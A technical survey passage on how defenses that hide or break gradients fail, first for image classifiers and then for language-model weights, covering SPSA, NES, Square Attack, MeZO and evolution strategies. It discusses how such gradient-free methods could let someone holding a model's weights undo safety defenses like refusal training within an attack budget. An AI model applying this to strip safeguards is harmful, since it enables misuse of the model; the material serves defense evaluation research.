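Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because some step in the computation has no useful derivative. One defense, thermometer encoding, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues left the forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass they replaced the encoding with a smooth function that resembles it. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but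 still useful over many steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a model with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy under the inventors' own attack and 0% under the new one. When the inventors combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy, which the new attack cut to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

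Defenses that randomize the image or the network produce stochastic gradients, so the gradient from one run describes only one random version of the model. One defense resized and padded every image at random. The paper that introduced it reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack, and described an attack covering many more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples of those choices, and accuracy fell to 0%.

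Vanishing and exploding gradients typically appear when a defense runs a network repeatedly and feeds each output back in, because backpropagation must pass through every repetition, as if through an extremely deep network. One remedy is to rewrite the input in terms of another variable, chosen so that the loop leaves the input unchanged and the attacker can skip it. PixelDefend, a defense of this type, uses a model of natural images to adjust each picture before classifying it. Substituting a different backward pass was enough to reduce its accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% originally claimed.

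These examples come from a case study of nine defenses accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely, by their count, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

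Nearly all the breaks in this study used repaired gradients, though people sometimes take it as proof that gradient-free attacks defeat masked gradients. The exception was a method for detecting adversarial examples, which failed against strong examples made on the original classifier without any adjustment for the detector. An attacker who can inspect the defense usually does better to repair the gradients, because ordinary backpropagation can then recover a slope for every pixel. The study is therefore strong evidence that an uninformative gradient is a poor indicator of robustness, but evidence that a search without gradients can also succeed has to come from other experiments.

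### Searching with outputs alone

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, provided some of that evidence at about the same time. They defined a model's obscurity to an attack as the difference between two losses:

obscurity = loss on the worst permitted inputs − loss on the inputs that the attack finds

Nobody can compute the first loss exactly for a large network, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it, and therefore on the obscurity. For defenses without usable gradients, they chose SPSA, a 1992 method that estimates the gradient by changing all the pixels at once in random directions and comparing the outputs.

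Uesato and colleagues used SPSA against two defenses. The first compresses each image as a JPEG file before classifying it, which breaks backpropagation because compression involves rounding. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this defense had 15% accuracy against adversarial examples made for the undefended network, and SPSA reduced that to 0%. The second defense, PixelDefend, had 75% accuracy against the strongest of the original attacks but only 10% against SPSA. Athalye and colleagues reached almost the same figure, 9%, by repairing the gradient, which suggests that both methods had found the same underlying weakness. SPSA averaged 8,192 random directions at each step, which took so much computation that Uesato and colleagues could test PixelDefend on only 100 images.

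They broke two other defenses with ordinary gradients. A denoising network that had won a defense competition fell from 75% accuracy under attack to 0% when they ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, which its inventors had not tried. A randomized defense fell from 36% to about 1% when they averaged over the randomness. Both original evaluations were weak because their attacks targeted a stand-in for the defended model.

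The number of queries required was the main obstacle to wider use of gradient-free attacks. An ImageNet classifier may take images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, which is 268,203 numbers. ZOO, an early black-box attack, uses two queries to estimate the slope for each number, so a full gradient would take 536,406 queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) instead used natural evolution strategies (NES), which add random noise to the whole image and weight each noise pattern by the output it produces. They showed that, in the form they used, this is equivalent to taking finite differences along random directions. Their attack made an undefended network give a specific wrong label, chosen at random, for 99.2% of 1,000 images. The median attack took 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number ZOO would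 need for a single full gradient.

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked the classifier when it returned only its top label, with no score. A small change to the image usually leaves that label unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped. They therefore added random noise to many copies of the image and measured how often the classifier returned the desired label. This frequency changes gradually as the image changes, so they could estimate its slope. The attack still succeeded on 90% of images, but the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million.

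### Large steps and small steps

SPSA and NES still follow an estimated gradient, so they can also fail when the loss is flat or jagged at the scale of their probes.

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm to attack classifiers without computing or estimating gradients. It keeps a small population of altered images, combines those closest to producing the desired wrong label, adds random changes and repeats. Against an undefended ImageNet network it succeeded every time, with a median of 11,081 queries, whereas ZOO succeeded on 18% of images and needed 2.6 million. Most of that saving came from not probing pixels one by one, since NES, which also avoids this, needed only 14,737 queries in the same comparison.

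The difference in method mattered more against defenses that round the image. GenAttack succeeded on 95% of ImageNet pictures when the defender had reduced the number of brightness levels, and on 89% when the defender had used JPEG compression, though for JPEG it could change pixels three times as much. ZOO succeeded on only 8% and 0%, probably because of the rounding. If a defense rounds brightness to the nearest tenth, a pixel at 0.50 gives the same result at 0.49 and 0.51, so a finite difference with a radius of 0.01 is zero. With a radius of 0.1, the two results differ. SPSA also uses finite differences but still defeated JPEG compression, perhaps because it moves every pixel at once and some are bound to cross a rounding threshold.

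*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, an even simpler procedure. At each step, the program recolours a randomly placed square of pixels as strongly as the bound allows, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. On one undefended ImageNet network, successful attacks took 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when the procedure changed scattered pixels independently. Much of its efficiency therefore comes from using squares, which suit the small square filters that these networks apply to images.

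Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether masking also affects gradient-free attacks. They attacked a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist a limited change to each pixel, but limited the total change to the image instead. Earlier work had shown that PGD suffers from gradient masking in this setting. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack when the total change was limited to 2.5. Each black-box attack had 10,000 queries per image.

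| Attack | How it searches | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | Follows the gradient | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 random starts | Follows the gradient | 36.0% |
| SignHunter | Tries only the most extreme pixel changes | 94.9% |
| SimBA | Adds small steps that it cannot later undo | 75.8% |
| Bandits | Estimates the gradient from finite differences | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | Makes large random changes and keeps improvements | 2.4% |

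Only Square Attack showed that the network had almost no robustness under this rule. Bandits did slightly better than 100 runs of PGD but still made the network look robust. Uesato and colleagues had thought the choice of gradient-free optimizer was relatively unimportant, after finding that SPSA and NES performed almost identically on an undefended ImageNet network. On this network, which had masked gradients, the choice changed the result by more than 90 percentage points.

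Restarting a gradient attack many times sometimes worked about as well as switching to a gradient-free one. Logit pairing, a defense that trains a network to give similar outputs for different images, kept 62.4% accuracy on handwritten digits against one run of the gradient attack PGD. Running PGD 10,000 times from random starting points lowered accuracy to 4.1%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 6.1% in a single run.

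### The diagnostic rule and its blind spots

A white-box attacker has everything a black-box attacker has, and the gradient as well, so a good white-box attack should never do worse. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned this into a test. If a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, that is strong evidence of gradient masking. They recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because equal averages can hide cases in which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. They suggest related checks as well:

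- Random noise of the permitted size should fool the model less often than a gradient-based attack.
- The success rate should rise as the bound grows, and reach 100% without one.
- Doubling the number of steps should not improve the result, or the attack has stopped too early.

Some defenses have kept at least as much accuracy under gradient-free attacks as under gradient-based ones. Uesato and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for an adversarially trained network under PGD and 51% under SPSA. Only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not SPSA. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports similar results for a later network, 61.1% under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA. Such results make masking less likely, though Uesato and colleagues called theirs far from conclusive.

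If a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient-based one, the gradient-based attack has certainly missed something, but if it does worse, the gradients may still be masked, because the gradient-free attack may have failed for other reasons. On the digit network in the table, one run of PGD left 69.2% accuracy and SimBA left 75.8%. Comparing the two would have shown no sign of masking, even though an attack existed that left only 2.4%.

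Carlini and colleagues warn particularly about randomized models, which they describe as the most common type that causes gradient-free attacks to fail. These attacks compare outputs, and randomness can hide the differences between them. Suppose that two probes differ by 0.001 and that randomness shifts each output by about 0.1. The attacker would have to average some 20,000 runs of each probe to reduce the noise to the size of the difference. Alzantot and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with a defense that deletes half the pixels at random and reconstructs them. They evaluated every candidate image 32 times, which raised the median to about 188,000 queries per attack, and succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images. An attacker who has the network can also average gradients over the randomness, and each of those gradients covers every pixel.

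### A recurrence in 2024

These checks were well known by 2024, but the problem came back with a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, collects predictions from many layers of the network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which discounts any layer or label whose scores are unusually high. The defense seemed promising partly because its gradients looked meaningful to people, a property that earlier researchers had seen in robust models. For example, following the gradient toward "cat" from a blank image produced cat-like features.

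In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its inventors' code and repeated the original evaluation, which used a standard suite of attacks called AutoAttack. Under these attacks, accuracy was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, a version with more categories. To check for masked gradients, they plotted the loss around an image and found many sharp spikes, which disappeared when they fixed the random choices. They also gave the network a new final layer that guaranteed every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one in only 60% of cases, so it was too weak to support the claimed robustness.

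Their own attack again restored a usable gradient by replacing CrossMax with a simple average during the search. They then tested the resulting images on the full defense.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| With CrossMax replaced during the search | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
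| With more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

None of these techniques was new, and Zhang and colleagues argue that breaking a defense is now mostly a matter of applying known methods thoroughly. Attackers' work also needs checking. The results in an earlier version of their report were wrong because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the bound. One of the defense's inventors found the mistake.

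### From pixels to weights

Some weight defenses closely resemble these image defenses. For instance, the Unidirectional Safety Gate returns a zero gradient for harmful examples, which fits the definition of a shattered gradient. But searching over weights differs from searching over pixels in ways that affect how far the image results apply to weight defenses.

The most obvious difference is size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the ImageNet images above have 268,203, while a model with seven billion weights has about 26,000 times as many as the larger image. But size alone doesn't determine how many queries a search needs. A basic version of GenAttack needed about 121 times as many queries on ImageNet images as on CIFAR-10 images, which are 87 times smaller. The ratio fell to 14 after Alzantot and colleagues changed the attack to search for a coarse noise pattern, enlarge it, and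 adjust its own settings. The number of queries depends largely on whether the search can find useful changes in a much smaller space. For images, the attacker knows that neighbouring pixels belong together and that the network processes them in small squares. Weights have no such obvious layout, so a search over them would need to exploit some other structure.

The goals also differ. An attack on an image needs one wrong answer on one picture, and often any wrong answer will do. On one undefended ImageNet network, the median Square Attack took a single query, so its initial random stripes fooled the network on at least half of the images. Someone who searches over weights has to lower the harmful loss across many different requests without breaking the model. But they need to succeed only once and can then use and share the altered model indefinitely, whereas an image attacker must start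 again with every picture. A search that would take far too much compute for one image might therefore be worthwhile for a model.

Finally, claims about image defenses apply within a bound on changes to the input. The bound makes a claim specific, for example that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel will fool the model, and one successful attack within it refutes the claim for that image. Carlini and colleagues say that defenders need such limits, and they list tampering with the network's weights among the attacks that fall outside them. Someone who has the weights can change them by any amount, so the search is limited by its cost and by the need to end up with a useful model.

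Athalye and colleagues reject limits on an attacker's computing power as artificial: if adversarial examples take ten seconds to find on one model and one second on another, the first model is no more robust. By that standard, SPSA refuted PixelDefend's claim however long it took. But most weight defenses are meant only to delay an attacker with limited computing power. Uesato and colleagues describe gradient-free optimizers as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones. If a gradient-free search defeated a weight defense using a thousand times the computation the defense was meant to withstand, it would show that the harmful loss can still be lowered, but the defender's claim about how much computation an attack needs could still be true.

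## Finite-difference fine-tuning and MeZO

SPSA, the gradient-free method that Uesato and colleagues used against image defenses, also works on a model's weights. Since 2023, researchers have used it to fine-tune language models with up to 66 billion weights, mainly to save memory, although theory had suggested it would be far too slow. Their results on ordinary tasks suggest what someone with the weights could do without gradients when no defense has changed the loss.

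### A gradient estimate from two losses

Let θ be the weights, d their number and L the loss on a batch of examples. The optimizer draws a random direction z, a list of d numbers that each come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It measures the loss a short way along z in both directions and forms the estimate

ĝ = z · [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / (2ε)

The fraction is a central finite difference, the slope of the loss along z. Multiplying it by z gives a list of d numbers that can replace the true gradient g in an ordinary gradient step.

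For example, the loss 5x² + 0.5y² has the gradient (10, 1) at x = 1, y = 1. Suppose z is (0.5, −1) and ε is 0.01. The two losses are 5.540175 and 5.460175, so the slope along z is 4 and the estimate is (2, −4). The first number is much too small and the second has the wrong sign. Even so, a step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the point to (0.98, 1.04) and lowers the loss from 5.5 to 5.34. The optimizer always moves downhill along the line it just measured, so a small enough step reduces the loss unless the slope along that line is zero.

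The errors also cancel on average. As ε shrinks, the slope along z approaches z·g, and component i of the estimate approaches zᵢ(z₁g₁ + … + z_d g_d). The average of zᵢ² is 1, and the average of zᵢzⱼ for two different weights is 0, so component i averages to gᵢ and the mean of ĝ is the gradient.

### The predicted slowdown

Although the estimate is right on average, it is far too long. Its squared length is (z·g)²‖z‖². If the first axis points along g, this becomes ‖g‖² · z₁²(z₁² + … + z_d²). The average of z₁⁴ is 3 and the average of each of the other d − 1 products is 1, which gives

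E‖ĝ‖² = (d + 2)‖g‖²

For a model with 13 billion weights, the estimate is typically about 114,000 times as long as the gradient, and nearly all of that length is noise in irrelevant directions.

This noise limits the learning rate. If no direction has a curvature above ℓ, a step changes the loss on average by at most

−η‖g‖² + ½η²ℓ · E‖ĝ‖²

With the exact gradient, the best learning rate is 1/ℓ, which guarantees a drop in the loss of ‖g‖²/(2ℓ). With the estimate, both the best learning rate and the guaranteed drop are d + 2 times smaller. By this reasoning, a model with 13 billion weights would need about 13 billion times as many steps. Averaging the estimate over n directions reduces the noise, but each direction requires another two forward passes, so the total number of passes hardly changes.

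### How MeZO works

Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, found that the slowdown was far smaller in practice. Their optimizer, MeZO, uses the two-point estimator with one random direction per step:

1. Choose a batch of examples and a random seed.
2. Generate z from the seed, add εz to the weights and compute the loss.
3. Generate the same z again, subtract 2εz and compute the loss.
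4. Add εz to restore the original weights.
5. Generate z once more and subtract the learning rate times the slope times z.

A random number generator produces the same numbers from the same seed, so the program can regenerate z instead of storing it, which would take as much memory as the model itself. MeZO therefore needs no more memory than running the model. Backpropagation has to keep activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, until the backward pass has used them. Adam also stores two running averages for every weight. Malladi and colleagues compared the two methods on OPT, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2022. The 30-billion-parameter version used 58 GB with MeZO, which fits on one 80 GB GPU, and 633 GB with Adam, which required eight such GPUs.

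Their measurements did not use checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing some activations during the backward pass. With checkpointing, a model with L layers typically needs to store activations for only about √L of them, or 8 layers out of 64, according to *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025). This narrows MeZO's memory advantage but requires extra computation.

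The seeds also let the fine-tuned model be stored compactly. Anyone with the original weights can rebuild it from one seed and the slope measured at each step. For a model with 66 billion weights fine-tuned for 20,000 steps, the seed and slopes take up less than 0.1 MB.

### Steps, computation and time

In the main experiment, Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-13B on 11 language tasks, with 1,000 training examples each. They tried MeZO on all the weights, on LoRA's added weights, and on a short trainable prefix. The best of the three beat Adam or came within 1% of it on seven tasks. MeZO ran for 20,000 steps, 32 times as many as Adam's 625.

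The difference in computation is somewhat larger. MeZO ran two forward passes on 16 examples at each step, or 640,000 single-example passes in all. Adam processed 5,000 examples. If a gradient takes two to four times as much computation as a forward pass, Adam did the equivalent of 10,000 to 20,000 forward passes, so MeZO used roughly 32 to 64 times as much computation.

The running times depend heavily on hardware. The table combines the measured time per step with the step counts from the main experiment, assuming the same counts for every model size.

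| Model | MeZO, time per step | Adam, time per step | MeZO, total GPU-hours | Adam, total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.8 s on 1 GPU | 0.8 s on 1 GPU | 4.5 | 0.14 |
| OPT-13B | 2.7 s on 1 GPU | 13.6 s on 4 GPUs | 15 | 9.5 |
| OPT-30B | 5.9 s on 1 GPU | 45.6 s on 8 GPUs | 33 | 63 |

For the smallest model, which fits on one GPU with either method, MeZO takes about 33 times as long as Adam. For the largest, MeZO uses fewer GPU-hours because Adam needs eight GPUs, which spend time exchanging data. Adam would still finish sooner, in about 8 hours compared with 33 for MeZO. Malladi and colleagues caution that the saving in GPU-hours depends on the implementation and is not inherent to the algorithm.

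### Objectives without a useful gradient

MeZO can also train on scores that backpropagation cannot optimize, such as accuracy. Accuracy stays the same when the weights change very slightly and jumps when an answer flips from wrong to right, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A perturbation of finite size may flip a few answers in a batch, producing a difference in accuracy that MeZO can use to update the weights.

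Malladi and colleagues used MeZO to train RoBERTa-large, a model with 350 million weights, with accuracy itself as the objective. On SST-2, where the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 92.7%, close to the 93.3% achieved with the ordinary loss. On TREC, where it sorts questions into six types, accuracy rose from 32.0% to only 68.6%, compared with 94.3% with the ordinary loss. A zeroth-order optimizer can use any score that a program can compute from the model's answers, but it learns less from scores that change in jumps.

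### Why billions of weights did not slow it more

The prediction of a 13-billion-fold slowdown assumes the worst case, in which the loss curves steeply in every direction. For a quadratic loss with Hessian H, the average change from one step is exactly

−η‖g‖² + ½η²[tr(H)‖g‖² + 2gᵀHg]

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the curvatures. Noise in a flat direction moves the weights but doesn't raise the loss, so the number of weights matters only through the total curvature.

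Consider a model with 1,000 weights in which only the first is wrong. It is 1 away from its best value and has a curvature of 1, so the loss is 0.5. One exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1 removes all of this loss. If the other 999 weights also have a curvature of 1, the term in square brackets is 1,002, and the best zeroth-order step reduces the loss by an average of 0.0005, about a thousandth of what the exact step achieves. If their curvature is only 0.001, the trace is 1.999 and the term in brackets is 3.999, so the best zeroth-order step removes 0.125 on average, a quarter of the loss. Adding another million weights with no curvature would change neither result.

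The effective rank r, the trace divided by the largest curvature, is 1,000 in the first case and 1.999 in the second. Malladi and colleagues prove that, with one Gaussian direction per step, the slowdown relative to SGD is about r + 2 rather than d + 2, which matches the example.

Their theorem requires the effective rank to stay low at every point the next step could reach. Measuring this rank for a large language model would take too much computation, so they relied on indirect evidence. Earlier studies had found that trained networks have large curvature in only a few directions, and that fine-tuning can succeed in a subspace with fewer than 200 dimensions. MeZO also learned about as fast when it trained all the weights as when it trained only LoRA's much smaller set, which is expected if the number of weights does not limit its speed.

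The argument also assumes that pretraining has already brought the model close to solving the task. A prompt helps by making the new task resemble pretraining. For sentiment classification, the prompt adds "It was" after the review, and the model fills in "great" or "terrible". Malladi and colleagues compared training with and without such prompts on RoBERTa-large, using 16 examples per category and a small budget of forward passes.

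| Task | With prompt | Without prompt | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2 categories) | 89.6% | 51.9% | 50% |
| SNLI (3 categories) | 65.1% | 34.8% | 33% |
| TREC (6 categories) | 66.7% | 19.5% | 17% |

Without a prompt, MeZO learned almost nothing. It seems to work well for bringing out abilities that a model nearly has, but there is much less reason to expect it to teach a model something unfamiliar. This matters for safeguards because refusal training usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place, while unlearning is meant to remove it.

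A second theorem, about reaching the lowest possible loss L*, needs a stronger condition called the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality:

½‖g‖² ≥ μ(L − L*)

The theorem assumes that the gradient is large whenever the loss is well above its minimum. This rules out plateaus, so the theorem offers no guarantee for a model that a defender has placed on one.

### Choosing the perturbation radius

With a finite radius, the mean of the estimate is no longer exactly the gradient of the loss. Dbouk, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2026), in *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, describe it as the gradient of a smoothed loss, which averages the loss over random weight changes of that size:

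L_ε(θ) = E[L(θ + εz)]

Because of smoothing, a wide probe can detect the edge of a plateau. Suppose the loss is 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise. At x = 1 the true slope is zero. The slope of the smoothed loss at that point is 0.11 when ε is 0.5, but less than 10⁻²⁰ when ε is 0.1, which is too small to detect by sampling. The radius ε therefore has to be comparable to the distance from the edge.

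In a large model, even a small radius for each weight produces a large total move. Changing 13 billion weights by about 0.001 each shifts the model by a total distance of 114, but by only about 0.001 along any one direction chosen in advance, such as the gradient. A radius large enough to probe far along a useful direction therefore also shifts the model far along all the others, and may damage it so badly that the two losses carry little information.

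Rounding limits how small the radius can be. Large models usually store weights in one of two 16-bit formats, FP16 or BF16. Near 0.05, FP16 values are about 0.00003 apart, and BF16 values are about 0.00024 apart. Adding 0.0001 to a weight of 0.05 therefore changes it in FP16, but in BF16 the result rounds back to the same number.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) compares finite differences with exact derivatives on GPT2-Large in BF16. A middle range of radii worked well, but the best value depends on the model's size and the number format.

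Training is more sensitive to the radius in some setups than in others. Malladi and colleagues saw little effect when they changed it a hundredfold on RoBERTa-large. *Zeroth-Order Riemannian Optimization on Fixed-Rank Manifolds for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of a related method on OPT-1.3B, where reducing the radius tenfold lowered accuracy on SST-2 only from 92.6% to 91.3%, but increasing it tenfold lowered accuracy to 69.8%. Switching from FP16 to BF16 lowered accuracy by 14.9 percentage points. These tests used only two random seeds per setting, but the differences are large enough that a failed zeroth-order run could easily be due to a poor radius or number format.

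Forward-mode differentiation avoids the radius by computing the exact slope along z in a single forward pass. Malladi and colleagues found that it used much less memory than backpropagation, though more than MeZO. But it measures only the local slope, so it loses the smoothing that lets a finite difference detect jumps.

### Better random directions

Most of MeZO's successors try to get more from each forward pass. *TerMeZO* (2026) lists methods that perturb only some of the weights, update a few layers at a time, estimate curvature, or work on models compressed to low precision. MeZO-SVRG instead reduces noise by periodically computing a more accurate gradient estimate and using it to correct the ones that take less compute. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits this method with more stable training and better convergence.

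Low-rank methods exploit the fact that, during fine-tuning, the gradient of a weight matrix is usually close to low-rank, meaning that a few patterns across its rows and columns account for most of it. MeZO's random perturbations lack this structure. *Enhancing Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning for Language Models with Low-Rank Structures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LOZO, which replaces them with the product UVᵀ of two thin random matrices. LOZO draws a new U at every step but keeps V for many steps. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 2, the search covers 8,192 dimensions while V is fixed, instead of 16.8 million.

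A random subspace may contain little of the gradient, so later methods choose the subspace more carefully. *RoZO* (Song and Li, 2026) perturbs LoRA's matrices along directions consistent with their low-rank form and adjusts the perturbation radius during training. AdaSub-ZO, the method in *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Learnable Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026), learns its subspaces from forward passes. On OPT-1.3B, it beat the other zeroth-order methods overall and performed about as well as SGD on two tasks, though SGD remained a strong baseline.

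*AGZO* (2026) uses the model's activations to choose perturbation directions. During training of Qwen3-0.6B, its gradient estimates consistently had a higher cosine similarity to the true gradient than MeZO's did, but both similarities were small. A random direction among 600 million weights has an expected similarity of only about 0.00003 in magnitude.

Other refinements borrowed from first-order training have helped less. Adam gives each weight its own step size, based on the average square of its past gradients. Dbouk and colleagues show why this fails for zeroth-order estimates. With one direction per step, the average square of component k is

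‖g‖² + 2g_k²

Suppose a model has a million weights, one with a slope of 10 and the others with a slope of 1. The squares of the true slopes differ by a factor of 100, but the squares of the estimated slopes average 1,000,299 and 1,000,101. Adam therefore gives all the weights nearly the same step size. In tests that trained LoRA weights on Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models, a zeroth-order version of Adam did about as well as the plain method with a well-chosen learning rate, although it was less sensitive to poor learning rates. Estimating the slope separately for each block of layers reduced the number of steps, but each step took more computation, so there was no overall saving.

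### Many directions per step

Malladi and colleagues found little benefit from averaging several directions when the total number of forward passes was fixed. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, reached the opposite conclusion with a larger budget. They used 160 directions and 128 examples per step on OPT-13B, which made the estimate steady enough to use a learning rate 500 times MeZO's.

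Their method, 1.5-SPSA, also computes the loss at the unperturbed weights. Three losses along a line are enough to estimate the curvature in that direction:

c = [L(θ + εz) − 2L(θ) + L(θ − εz)] / ε²

The method gives less weight to directions with high curvature c, dividing their contribution by |c|⁰·¹ when |c| is above 1. A curvature of 100 million reduces the contribution about sixfold. On artificial quadratic losses, the weighting made little difference when the curvatures were similar and reduced the number of steps up to sevenfold when one was much larger than the rest.

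On SST-2, 1.5-SPSA reached 94.5% in 70 steps, compared with 91.4% for MeZO and 92.0% for Adam. But each step took 2,560 forward passes on batches of 16 examples, for a total of about 179,000. Chaubard and colleagues say that this is less computation than MeZO used, but they count 100,000 steps for MeZO, while Malladi and colleagues ran only 20,000 on OPT-13B. Compared with that run, 1.5-SPSA used about 4.5 times as many passes. Its advantages are higher final accuracy and passes that can run in parallel.

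### The remaining gap with backpropagation

Song and Li compare three zeroth-order methods with Adam on OPT-13B, again with 1,000 training examples per task. The scores are percentages.

| Task | MeZO | LOZO | RoZO | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 91.3 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| RTE (logical inference) | 68.2 | 70.5 | 71.1 | 70.9 |
| CB (logical inference) | 66.1 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
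| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 68.1 | 71.9 | 72.5 | 76.9 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 61.5 | 63.5 | 63.8 | 63.5 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 59.4 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 70.1 |
| MultiRC (reading) | 59.4 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 71.1 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 88.1 | 89.1 | 89.6 | 79.1 |
| ReCoRD (reading) | 81.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 74.1 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 81.8 | 84.9 | 85.1 | 84.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 31.4 | 30.7 | 32.7 | 31.3 |

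RoZO beats Adam on seven tasks and averages only about one point lower, but these results make the methods look closer than they are, because Adam left the model worse on COPA and ReCoRD than it was before training. On CB, WiC and MultiRC, RoZO is still 8 to 14 points behind. MeZO's original 2023 results had large gaps on the same three tasks. 1.5-SPSA nearly closes the smaller gap on BoolQ, with 76.5%, but reaches only 61.9% on WiC.

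Evidence on newer models is thinner. Chaubard and colleagues used 1.5-SPSA to train Qwen3-1.7B to use software tools and reached 79.0% accuracy in 24 steps, while Adam's best result was 77.0% after about 285 steps. They acknowledge that they did not tune backpropagation for such large batches, so the comparison doesn't show that 1.5-SPSA is better in general. Dbouk and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's score on SQuAD from 31.5 to about 83 with several zeroth-order methods, but their main comparison has no first-order results.

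*Trust the Direction, Search the Step* (McGee, Bergou and Dutta, 2026) combines the two approaches, taking the direction from backpropagation and using two extra loss measurements to choose the step size. This often improved on a fixed step size. A few forward passes are enough to choose a step size, but they give very little information about direction. A weight holder whose gradients are blocked could not use this method, because it still relies on backpropagation.

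1.5-SPSA still uses far more computation than Adam. Chaubard and colleagues take their Adam scores for OPT-13B from Malladi and colleagues, whose Adam runs used the equivalent of 10,000 to 20,000 passes through single examples. On SST-2, 1.5-SPSA used about 2.9 million, roughly 140 to 290 times as many.

That is still feasible for many weight holders. *GRZO* (2026), a paper on another zeroth-order method, reports that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B or OPT-13B on one task takes four to eight hours on a server with eight GPUs. A 70-step run of 1.5-SPSA would fall well within an attack budget of 500 updates, even though it takes more computation than thousands of ordinary gradient steps.

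## Evolution strategies and random perturbation of pretrained weights

MeZO tests a model along one random line at a time. An evolution strategy (ES) scores a population of randomly altered models, then moves the weights toward the changes in models that scored well and away from the changes in those that scored badly. Researchers have used such methods since the 1960s, but until 2025 they had rarely applied them to all the weights of a network with more than a few million. Several groups have since fine-tuned language models with up to 14 billion weights this way. Others have found that adding random noise sometimes improves a language model even without using the noise to estimate a direction.

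### One generation, step by step

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, describe the version that much of the later work on language models follows. It needs a reward function R, which scores a model's answers, a population size N, a noise scale σ and a learning rate α. Each generation has four steps:

1. Draw N lists of Gaussian noise, ε₁ to ε_N, each with one number for every weight.
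2. Add each list, multiplied by σ, to the current weights θ, and compute the reward Rᵢ = R(θ + σεᵢ) of the resulting model.
3. Convert the rewards to z-scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation: Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).
4. Add up the noise lists, weighted by their z-scores, and move the weights by (α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N).

The program stores random seeds instead of the noise, as in MeZO. The perturbed models always output the most likely next token, so differences in reward come only from the changes to the weights.

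For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its reward is x − 10y². It starts at (0, 0), where the reward is 0. With σ = 1, the noise lists (0.5, 1), (−0.5, 1), (0.5, −1) and (−0.5, −1) give rewards of −9.5, −10.5, −9.5 and −10.5. These have a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the z-scores are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The weighted average of the noise lists is (0.5, 0), because the y parts cancel and the x parts add up. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model moves to (0.05, 0) and its reward rises to 0.05, although all four perturbed models scored far below the original.

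### Differences from a two-point estimate

An evolution strategy averages the same two-point estimates as MeZO if it uses noise in mirrored pairs, ε and −ε, and updates the weights using raw rewards. On average, both methods follow the gradient of the smoothed loss or reward. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) compares MeZO to an evolution strategy with a population of two.

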